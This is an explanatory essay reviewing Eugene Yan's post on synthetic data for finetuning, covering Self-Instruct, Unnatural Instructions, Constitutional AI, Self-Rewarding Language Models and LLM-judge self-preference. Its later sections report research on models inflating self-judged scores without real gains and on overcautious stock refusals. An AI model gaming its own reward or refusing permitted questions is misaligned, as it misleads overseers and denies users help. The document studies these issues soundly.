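# Eugene Yan on Synthetic Data for Finetuning and Distillation

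## The post, its author and its readers

Eugene Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* surveys ways to train language models on text written by language models. Yan published it on a personal website on 11 February 2024. The site lists it as a 42-minute read, and it describes 21 models and methods, the oldest from December 2022. Yan defines synthetic data as data generated by a model or a simulated environment, rather than text that already exists on the internet or that people have labelled for the purpose. The post draws entirely on published papers and reports no original experiments, so its claims are as reliable as the papers they come from.

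Yan builds machine-learning systems in industry and writes about how to do it. Yan was a Senior Applied Scientist at Amazon when the post came out, and Yan's GitHub profile from that spring described the job as helping customers read more. By November 2026, Yan's home page listed Anthropic as the employer. Anthropic makes the Claude models and published *Constitutional AI*, one of the papers in the post. Yan wrote about that paper while still at Amazon.

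### The three stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the tokens in the training examples become more probable.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before. The resulting model has learned a lot of grammar, facts and code, but it only continues text. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may well write more requests for soup recipes instead of a recipe.

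Instruction-tuning fixes that. The developers continue training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and only the examples have changed. This is also called supervised finetuning, abbreviated as SFT in Yan's table.

In preference-tuning, a rater compares two or more responses to the same instruction and marks the best one, which is often easier than writing a good response. The usual next step is to train a preference model (many papers call it a reward model) on these choices. Given an instruction and a response, it returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of response that raters picked. The language model then writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human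 feedback (RLHF).

A model can also do the rating. Its comparisons or scores are called AI feedback, and reinforcement learning on them is called RLAIF. The term comes from the *Constitutional AI* paper, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a book on RLHF. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. This difference largely explains the interest in the method.

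"Finetuning" normally covers only the training that follows pretraining. Yan's title is therefore narrower than the post, which has examples from all three stages.

### Two sources of data, and two meanings of distillation

Yan sorts synthetic data by which model produced it. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) generates text or judgements, and a weaker model (the student) trains on them. In self-improvement, a model trains on its own output, usually after filtering or scoring, and often over several rounds.

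"Distillation" had a narrower technical meaning before this one, and the two are easy to mix up. In the older method the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher assigns 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne. Writing p for the student's own probabilities, the student pays a penalty of

−[0.90 log p(Canberra) + 0.08 log p(Sydney) + 0.02 log p(Melbourne)]

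and this is smallest when the student's three numbers equal the teacher's. The student learns the answer, and it also learns that Sydney is the most tempting wrong one. In distillation as Yan uses the word, the teacher just writes "Canberra". The penalty shrinks to −log p(Canberra), and the information about Sydney is gone.

Lambert traces the step from matching a teacher's probabilities to training on its text back to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. They wanted a student to match a teacher over whole output sequences, not one token at a time. Doing this exactly means summing over every sequence the teacher could write, and there are far too many. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single high-probability output from the teacher, which turns the calculation into ordinary training on the teacher's text. So distillation in Yan's sense is a rough approximation to the older kind. It is also much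 easier, because it needs only text that anyone with a paid account at a model provider can get. Matching probabilities requires access to them, and often requires that teacher and student split text into the same tokens.

Later usage has blurred the line between Yan's two sources. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts both copying probabilities and training on a teacher's text as distillation. It sorts methods along four axes, one of which is whether the teacher is a separate stronger model or the student itself, so self-improvement can be a kind of distillation. Lambert describes one such method, in which a model processes the same response twice, once with a hint or a correct example in its prompt and once without, and training moves the unaided probabilities towards the aided ones. Researchers call this self-distillation, but in Yan's terms it would be self-improvement, since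 no stronger model is involved.

### The table

Near the top of the post, Yan gives a table with the two sources as rows and the three training stages as columns. Its six cells contain 23 names. Yan does not discuss two of the names, TinyStories and AlpaGasus, any further.

The fullest example of pretraining by distillation is phi-1, a small Microsoft model (1.3 billion parameters) that writes short Python functions. Microsoft had GPT-3.5 write programming textbooks, then pretrained phi-1 on these and real code. It chose the real code by having GPT-4 grade 100,000 samples for educational value, then training a simple classifier on the grades to filter the rest. GPT-3.5 also wrote exercises for instruction-tuning, so phi-1 is an example of instruction-tuning by distillation too.

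Yan's scheme works least well for pretraining by self-improvement, because neither of his two entries there is a model learning from its own output. One is AlphaGeometry, Google's system for olympiad geometry problems. Its developers sampled random geometric premises and used a symbolic deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of inference, to derive what followed. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, on which they pretrained a language model. The data are synthetic by Yan's definition, which allows for simulated environments, but no language model wrote them. The other entry is WRAP, from Apple. The researchers used Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to rephrase web pages in four styles, from toddler-simple to scholarly. They then trained models of 128 million to 1.3 billion parameters on an even mix of rephrased and original text. Yan's heading for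 this half of the post describes self-improvement as "non-distillation", which fits AlphaGeometry well enough but not WRAP, where a bigger model writing for smaller ones looks like plain distillation.

The instruction-tuning column has the most entries. Alpaca is typical of those on the distillation side. Its makers used GPT-3.5 to generate 52,000 instruction-following examples for less than $500, then finetuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama on them. They started with 175 human-written examples, giving GPT-3.5 a few at a time to imitate. Such a starter set is called seed data, and most of the methods in the post need one.

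On the self-improvement side, Meta's instruction backtranslation runs the usual process in reverse. It works like this:

1. Take 3,200 human-written pairs as seed data, and train a "backward" model that sees a response and guesses the instruction.
2. Run that model over 502,000 passages of human-written web text, so that every passage gets an instruction it might have been answering.
3. Have another model, finetuned on the same seed pairs, score each new pair from 1 to 5, and keep only the high scorers.
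4. Finetune on what is left, use the improved model to score the candidates again, and finetune once more.

The synthetic part is only the instruction. People wrote the responses, though not as responses to anything.

Starling-7B is the only entry for preference-tuning by distillation. Its makers collected seven responses to each prompt from models such as GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 ranked them. They trained a reward model on the rankings using the Plackett–Luce model, a formula that turns a set of scores into the probability of a particular ranking. Yan says the dataset has 183 prompts and 3.8 million pairwise comparisons. But seven responses make only 21 pairs, so there must be 183,000 prompts to give 3.8 million comparisons.

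NVIDIA's SteerLM is one of three entries for preference-tuning by self-improvement. NVIDIA used human labels to train a model to rate responses for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. It then trained a second model to write responses, given an instruction and a set of target ratings. The second model wrote new responses aiming for the best ratings, the first model rated them, and the rated responses became training data for another round. SteerLM doesn't compare responses with each other, so it is preference-tuning only in the looser sense that feedback about quality steers the model. *Constitutional AI*, another of the three, also appears in the instruction-tuning column.

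*A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models*, an academic review from October 2024, also separates distillation from self-improvement, and it puts TinyStories and Self-Instruct in the same categories as Yan does. Its only addition is to divide distillation by whether the teacher is a general model or one built for a particular domain such as code. Separating distillation from self-improvement was probably fairly natural by 2024.

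### The trade-off

Yan argues that distillation is useful because it transfers knowledge and reasoning skill from a strong model to a weaker one that is cheaper to run. The drawback is that developers depend on someone else's model and terms of service, which may forbid using the output to train their own models. Yan mentions that ByteDance's account was suspended over this.

Self-improvement needs no outside supplier or permission, but Yan argues that it limits learning to what the model could already do and "can amplify biases and errors". If a model regularly gets a fact wrong and then trains on its own answers, the mistake becomes more probable. A filter only helps if it catches the mistake, and a model that grades itself may miss it for the same reason it made it.

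The dependence comes from using another company's model rather than from distillation itself. Lambert notes that laboratories often train a large model for internal use and distil from that. Yan also leaves out a limit of distillation: whoever already has the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. For self-improvement, the limit Yan describes should matter most when nothing new enters the loop, but several of the post's own examples do add something new. Instruction backtranslation uses half a million passages by human authors, SteerLM's ratings derive from human labels, and AlphaGeometry's proofs come from a rule-following engine.

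### Readers

There is little evidence of who read the post or what they did with it, though the site had 285,000 unique visitors in 2024 and 9,500 email subscribers by the end of that year. Yan evidently thinks well of the post, and put it first among ten surveys of machine-learning techniques on the site's "Start here" page, *Key themes in my work*. Yan's *2024 Year in Review* also lists synthetic data for finetuning among the subjects studied that year.

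The post is not among the 21 that Yan lists as having more than 50,000 reads. The list includes *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs*, which Yan and several friends published later in 2024, so the post's age doesn't explain its absence. Yan's reputation among engineers seems to come partly from other work. Latent Space's *2025 papers*, a December 2024 reading list for AI engineers, recommends Yan as a guide to prompting.

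A limited search of the web and research preprints found no Hacker News thread, newsletter, course list or paper that cites the post. The only visible instance of readers disputing its content is in replies to a tweet, which led Yan to add a correction about one method in March 2024.

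## Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions: a model's own data against a stronger model's

Yan uses two papers to show how self-improvement differs from distillation. They came out a day apart in December 2022, and both finetuned a model on tens of thousands of instructions and answers written by a language model. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) finetuned GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 had written. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) finetuned a smaller model, T5-LM, on data from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already instruction-tuned. Yan's figures match the papers, but the post explains one filter wrongly, and its headline gain of 33% needs a unit.

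### How Self-Instruct works

The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks. Each has an instruction, an answer and, where necessary, an input. One task is to suggest a breakfast with protein but no eggs. Another is to decide whether a sentence is toxic, with the sentence supplied as the input.

GPT-3 had no instruction-tuning and only continued text, so the prompt is an unfinished list. It has a heading, eight numbered tasks, and then "Task 9:" with nothing after it, and GPT-3 carries on from there. Six of the eight tasks are human-written seeds and two come from GPT-3's earlier output, to add variety. (In the first round all eight are seeds.)

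Most new instructions need an input and an answer before they can be used for training. For tasks other than classification, GPT-3 reads the instruction, makes up an input, and then answers. When it used this order for classification, the examples were often lopsided. Asked to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly all the examples had the same answer, and a model could fit them by giving that answer every time. Self-Instruct therefore reverses the order for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. Starting with the output makes little sense for an essay or an email, which has no short list of possible answers. To determine which order to use, GPT-3 labels each new instruction as classification or not after seeing 12 classification tasks and 19 others from the seed data.

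The researchers then filtered out instructions with words like "image" or "graph", which a text-only model can't handle, and instructions that were too long or too short. They also removed exact duplicates and examples that had the same input but different answers. They kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7.

Yan describes ROUGE-L as measuring the longest shared substring. It actually uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the two texts have m and n words, then

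P = LCS/m, R = LCS/n, ROUGE-L = 2PR/(P + R)

"Write a short poem about rain" and "Write a short story about rain" each have six words, and five of them match in order ("Write a short … about rain"). Precision and recall are therefore both 5/6, ROUGE-L is 0.83, and the filter rejects the second instruction. If the filter used the longest common substring, which can't have gaps, the match would be only "Write a short", or three words out of six. The score would then be 0.5, and the filter would keep both instructions.

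The real filter is therefore stricter than the post suggests. It is also fairly crude, because it compares only wording. Writing a poem and writing a story are different tasks, but the filter treats the two instructions as near-copies. "Compose a brief verse on rainfall" means the same as the first instruction but would pass easily, because they share only the word "a".

Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 input–answer pairs. Generating them cost about $600, and finetuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338.

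### How Unnatural Instructions works

Honovich and colleagues needed only 15 seed examples, in five sets of three, from the training portion of Super-Natural Instructions, a large human-written collection of language tasks. Each prompt shows one set of three followed by the heading "Example 4", and text-davinci-002 writes the fourth example. Each example has an instruction, an input and a line of constraints (for instance, that the answer must be A, B, C or D), but no answer.

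Unnatural Instructions generates the answers in a separate step because the researchers wanted varied tasks and accurate answers. They generated the tasks using nucleus sampling with p = 0.99. At each step, the model collects the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 99%, then picks one at random in proportion to its probability. This excludes only the least likely tokens, so the same three examples can lead to thousands of different tasks. They generated the answers using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In a small test, generating tasks and answers together in one random pass lowered the trained model's score from 46.9 to 45.2. Leaving out the constraints line when generating answers lowered the score by about three points.

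Minimal filtering left 68,478 examples. The researchers then had a model rephrase each instruction in two other ways, usually shorter and less formal. For example, a long instruction about deciding whether a recipe is savoury or sweet became a one-line question. The inputs and answers stayed the same. The rephrasings brought the dataset to 240,670 examples.

### Why half-correct data helped

Both teams checked 200 of their own examples by hand. In the Self-Instruct sample, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and 58% of the answers were acceptable. Only 54% of the examples passed all three checks, compared with 56.5% (113) for Unnatural Instructions. Of the 87 Unnatural Instructions examples that failed, 9 had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that didn't fit the task, and 43 had wrong answers.

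So the stronger model's data was hardly more correct than GPT-3's. The difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance with samples this small, and different people also judged different tasks.

Yan was "astounded" that data with so many errors could help. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the bad examples still had the right format or were partly correct. Honovich and colleagues give a nice case. One instruction promised a list of countries and capitals, but the input was just a clue about a capital city on two continents. They marked the example as incorrect because the list was missing, but the answer, Istanbul, does at least match the clue about two continents. (Turkey's capital is actually Ankara, so this example is worse than they thought.)

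The benchmark results support the explanation about format. Both papers used the test set of Super-Natural Instructions, which has 119 tasks the models had not seen in training. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's answer with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8.

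But 6.8 is a very low starting score. T5-LM, also without instruction-tuning and about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7 in the same comparison. GPT-3 did badly because it wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. Even examples with wrong answers can train a model to give a short answer and then stop. The benchmark gains also levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which seems far too few to add much knowledge.

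A second test was closer to ordinary use. Wang and colleagues wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email and social media, and judged the answers themselves. When answers with minor errors counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001. On this test, the model kept improving with more training instructions, up to about 16,000.

Yan doubts that data like this would suit pretraining. Neither paper tested this, but the doubt is reasonable. A well-formed answer that names the wrong capital city is still a decent example of how to answer a question, but it could teach a model a false fact.

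### What the stronger model adds

T5-LM scored 51.9 after training on Unnatural Instructions, while GPT-3 scored 39.9 with Self-Instruct. The gap is weak evidence about distillation, because the students were different models and the Unnatural Instructions seeds came from the benchmark's own training set. Some of the 51.9 probably came from familiarity with the benchmark's format, since adding the rephrased instructions lowered the benchmark score to 49.3 but raised the score on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, from 42.0 to 50.7.

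An ablation in the Self-Instruct paper is a much fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, a stronger model, rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 finetuned on these answers did 10% better than GPT-3 finetuned on its own in human evaluation on the 252 new instructions. Only the answers differed, so the gain must come from them.

Honovich and colleagues varied which model wrote the training data, using sets of 2,000 examples to train T5-LM. T5-LM scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when GPT-3 wrote both.

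Both experiments suggest that a weak model can write decent tasks, and that a stronger one is mainly useful for answering them. The 4.1 figure exaggerates the difference, though, because GPT-3 often started with the right answer and then rambled. Wang and colleagues got usable answers from GPT-3 by putting worked examples in the prompt and cutting off the output when the model began a new task.

### What students learn from teachers

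Alpaca, which came out three months later, combined the two ideas by using Self-Instruct's seeds and recipe but having a stronger model write the data. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report that in blind comparisons judged by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 against its teacher, text-davinci-003, and lost 89. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

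In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model like Alpaca matches its teacher or only sounds like it. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion one's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

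The students had mostly picked up style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time and the trained one 81%. Narrow training worked better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the two models scored 22 and 27. Format may explain part of that improvement too, because the test requires an exact match and the 6,000 answers were only a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that finetuning mainly helps a model use the knowledge it got in pretraining, and that copying ChatGPT broadly would take vastly more data than their 150 million tokens.

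Starling-7B, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings, shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* confirms that the dataset has 183,000 prompts. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that the training raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, from 7.81 to 8.09. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 64.3 to 63.9. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, so the chat gain partly reflects Starling learning to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

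With Orca, Microsoft tried to pass on more of the teacher's reasoning. According to Yan, it collected a million responses from GPT-4 and five million from GPT-3.5, with prompts that told the teacher to think step by step or justify its answer. It then finetuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on the responses.

Developers now do something similar with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working (a trace) before they answer. Distillation looks much better here than it did in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces clearly beat a model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives their average scores as 71.55 and 58.45. It also cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, where the gap was much smaller (60.71 against 58.91).

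The student may even gain abilities that its base model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a seven-billion-parameter student of R1 could solve problems that its base model could not, and that reinforcement learning didn't have this effect. At least for reasoning, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 view that finetuning only brings out abilities the model already has.

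Half-correct data has a close parallel here as well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,600 maths traces, and then repeated the training with traces that they had damaged in various ways or that reached the wrong answer. These are the averages over four maths benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
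|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, two-thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct traces, all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

(The paper's own table has 56.7 in the first row, but the four scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in its text.)

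Traces that never reached a right answer still gave about three-quarters of the gain. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain, even though each step was intact. The student seems to learn how to organise a long solution, including when to check its work and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since one of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions.

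Smaller students may tolerate flawed traces less well. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) found that they generally learned better from traces without failed steps, and that even a correct trace could be too hard for them to learn from. The teacher's style matters too. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. Switching to the terser teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking whether a correct trace suits a student by showing the student part of it, letting the student continue, and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

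Distillation can also make students worse, and researchers may miss this if they only compare distilled students with each other. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran earlier maths experiments and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases the students had got worse. Unlike the GPT-3 of 2022, these were recent models that were already instruction-tuned and could do a good deal of maths. Distillation did help on most of 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers started more than 30 points ahead. When one teacher was much better than another, its students usually did as well or better, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. The quality of its reasoning mattered less.

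## Constitutional AI and models that judge their own answers

Self-Instruct never checked whether GPT-3's answers were right. In two later methods from Yan's post, a model also judges the answers, and its judgements become training data. Constitutional AI uses them to make an assistant less harmful, and Self-Rewarding Language Models uses them to improve answers in general. Yan classifies both as self-improvement. Both methods worked, but they relied on human judgements more than that term implies.

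### Constitutional AI: criticise and revise

In 2022 Anthropic had an assistant that it had trained, with human feedback, only to be helpful, so it would often help with crimes too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The "constitution" is a set of short written principles. The first phase works like this:

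1. Give the helpful assistant a request meant to draw out something harmful, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. In the paper's example, it recommends an app.
2. Pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the assistant to criticise its answer under it. One principle asks whether the answer is suitable for young children, and another whether it encourages crime.
3. Ask the assistant to rewrite the answer. It now warns that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
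4. Repeat with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. Finetune a pretrained model on the original requests paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques.

People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests, and a model wrote the rest. Four revisions per request gave about 731,000 revised answers. The researchers also mixed in the assistant's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless requests to keep the new model useful.

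The critiques were often poor. In one example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision sensibly advises against theft and suggests food banks. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality is too intense for young children. The revisions were still usually fine, and large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and rewrote the answer directly.

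### Constitutional AI: choose between two answers

In the second phase, the newly finetuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model, usually one with no training beyond pretraining, receives the request, the two answers (labelled A and B) and a principle. The principle comes from a second list of 16, which Yan doesn't mention. One principle on the list is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the log-probabilities the model gives A and B as the next token.

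Suppose these are −0.4 for A and −1.6 for B. As probabilities they are 0.67 and 0.20, and the other 0.13 belongs to tokens that are neither A nor B. Dividing by the sum gets rid of this remainder:

0.67/(0.67 + 0.20) ≈ 0.77 and 0.20/(0.67 + 0.20) ≈ 0.23

The training label for this pair is therefore 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B, where a human rater would just have picked A.

The usual way to turn a preference model's scores for the two answers, s(A) and s(B), into a probability that A is better is

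σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1/(1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Training pushes this towards 0.77, which requires a score gap of log(0.77/0.23) ≈ 1.2. If the label for A were exactly 1, training would keep widening the gap without limit. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the softer labels.

They also had the feedback model reason before choosing. This improved its accuracy, but the reasoning usually ended by naming an answer, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 became 0.6, which cut the target gap from 4.6 to 0.4. Without the limit, the final model's responses were more extreme.

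The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these synthetic comparisons, one per harmful request, plus 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The remaining training was ordinary reinforcement learning, using the preference model's scores as the reward. The paper calls this RLAIF, a term Yan never uses.

### What Constitutional AI achieved

Crowdworkers tested the models by conversing with two at a time and picking the better reply at each turn. They found the final model less harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, even at the same level of helpfulness. The model from the first phase alone was both more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on human labels.

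The clearest change was that the Constitutional AI model was less evasive. The model trained with human labels often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, even when asked why prisons hold so many Black and Brown people. The Constitutional AI model answered that question and almost never gave stock refusals.

The comparison on harmlessness was somewhat unfair, though. The older model had learned from crowdworkers who chose the more harmless reply, which rewarded refusing. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They disclose the change and think it lowered the older model's score. Yan reports that the older model's harmlessness declined during training, probably because it grew more evasive, but he doesn't mention the new instructions.

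Too much training against the preference model also led to harsh responses to people who made harmful requests, or to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

Smaller models can struggle with the method. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated it on Llama 3-8B, using about 10,000 revised conversations and 5,000 comparisons. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and the trained model ended some answers by repeating its goodbyes. This is an example of the amplified errors Yan warns about. Zhang attributes the problem to the model's size, but cleaning the revisions might have been enough to prevent it.

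*Constitutional AI* needs a model that can recognise harm in its own answers, and not all small models can. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm when criticising their answers. Llama-3.1 often recognised it, but sometimes only added a warning and left the harmful content in.

### Is it self-improvement?

Yan has good grounds for calling Constitutional AI "self-improvement", since Bai and colleagues use the term in their abstract and no stronger model is involved. But the assistant that writes the revisions learned to be helpful from human ratings, and human comparisons make up 43% of the preference model's training data. Only the harmlessness labels are synthetic, and they usually come from a separate pretrained model rather than the one being trained.

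The researchers expected that models could be trained to be helpful without human labels too, but they didn't try it. Zhang's version is even further from self-improvement because GPT-4o chose between the answers, which makes the second phase distillation by Yan's definition.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January for its general-access models, is very different from the 16 principles. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long. It mostly explains reasons and priorities, with a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make bioweapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic still uses it to produce synthetic data and rank responses.

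### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write the answers and judge them. A preference model normally stays fixed while the language model trains against it, but they wanted a judge that would improve along with the answers.

Yan names llama2-70b-chat as the model being trained, but it was the pretrained Llama 2 70B. The chat version only wrote new prompts. Meta had trained the chat version on more than a million human annotations, so starting from it would have given the method a big advantage.

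The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The data included 3,200 instructions with good answers and 1,630 examples of judging, according to the current version of the paper (Yan gives 1,775 for the latter). To make the judging examples, the researchers took prompts for which people had ranked several answers. A model finetuned on the 3,200 pairs wrote a short justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept only the judgements that matched the human ranking.

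The judging prompt awards up to five points, one for each of these:

- being relevant
- covering a substantial part of the question
- answering the basics in a useful way
- being well organised and clearly written from an assistant's perspective
- showing expert knowledge and fitting the question closely

The wording of this prompt mattered a lot. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using the prompt from instruction backtranslation, which describes five grades and asks the model to choose one.

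For each new instruction, the model writes four answers and scores each three times, because its scores for the same answer vary. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores become a preference pair, and the other two go unused. If all four averages tie, the instruction produces no pair.

The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the penalty is

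−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, and β is 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0 and the penalty is 0.69. If training raises the winner's log-probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5, the bracket is 10 and the penalty falls to 0.31.

Yuan and colleagues count three rounds, but the first is just finetuning on the seed data. GPT-4 compared each round's model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 prompts:

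| Round | Training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed data | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 3,964 pairs judged by the round 1 model | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 pairs judged by the round 2 model | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the judge improved by only three percentage points. The seed examples of judging, which depended on human rankings, had already raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. When the researchers left these examples out, the scores mostly converged on 4, and the two self-judged rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs.

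The win rates probably overstate the improvement, because answers in round 3 were 2.3 times as long as in round 1 and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the later rounds too. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with definite answers, the score fell from 60.3 to 57.7 between rounds 1 and 3. Yuan and colleagues think the training mainly helps the model use what it already knows. They left open whether the model could learn to raise its own scores without giving better answers.

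### Does a model reward its own mistakes?

A model that judges its own answers may miss its mistakes and favour its own style. Much of the research on this is about self-preference, a model's tendency to prefer its own answers to those of other models.

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this justified preference from bias by using questions with known answers and looking at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on a maths test, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. Having judges reason at length before deciding reduced the problem.

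That 86% may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being better than the right one and other models' wrong answers about 29%, so only the six-point difference counts as self-preference. Across four earlier studies, this control accounted for about 90% of the measured effect, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The control also left little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps.

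Some self-preference does seem to be real. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that it depends partly on the style of the text and on the judge's own post-training data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges' uncertainty can't easily explain this for the better models, because guessing would have moved their own answers down towards the middle of the ranking.

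Self-preference matters less for training, though. In both Constitutional AI and Self-Rewarding, the answers in each pair come from the same model, so the judge can't favour its own answers over another model's. It matters more whether the judge can tell that model's good answers from its bad ones. A wrong label does the same damage whether it comes from bias or poor judgment, so the findings of Roytburg and colleagues are less reassuring here than they seem.

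Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this directly. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were actually right stayed at about 0.20. At the start, it accepted 96.4% of its right answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones:

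0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716

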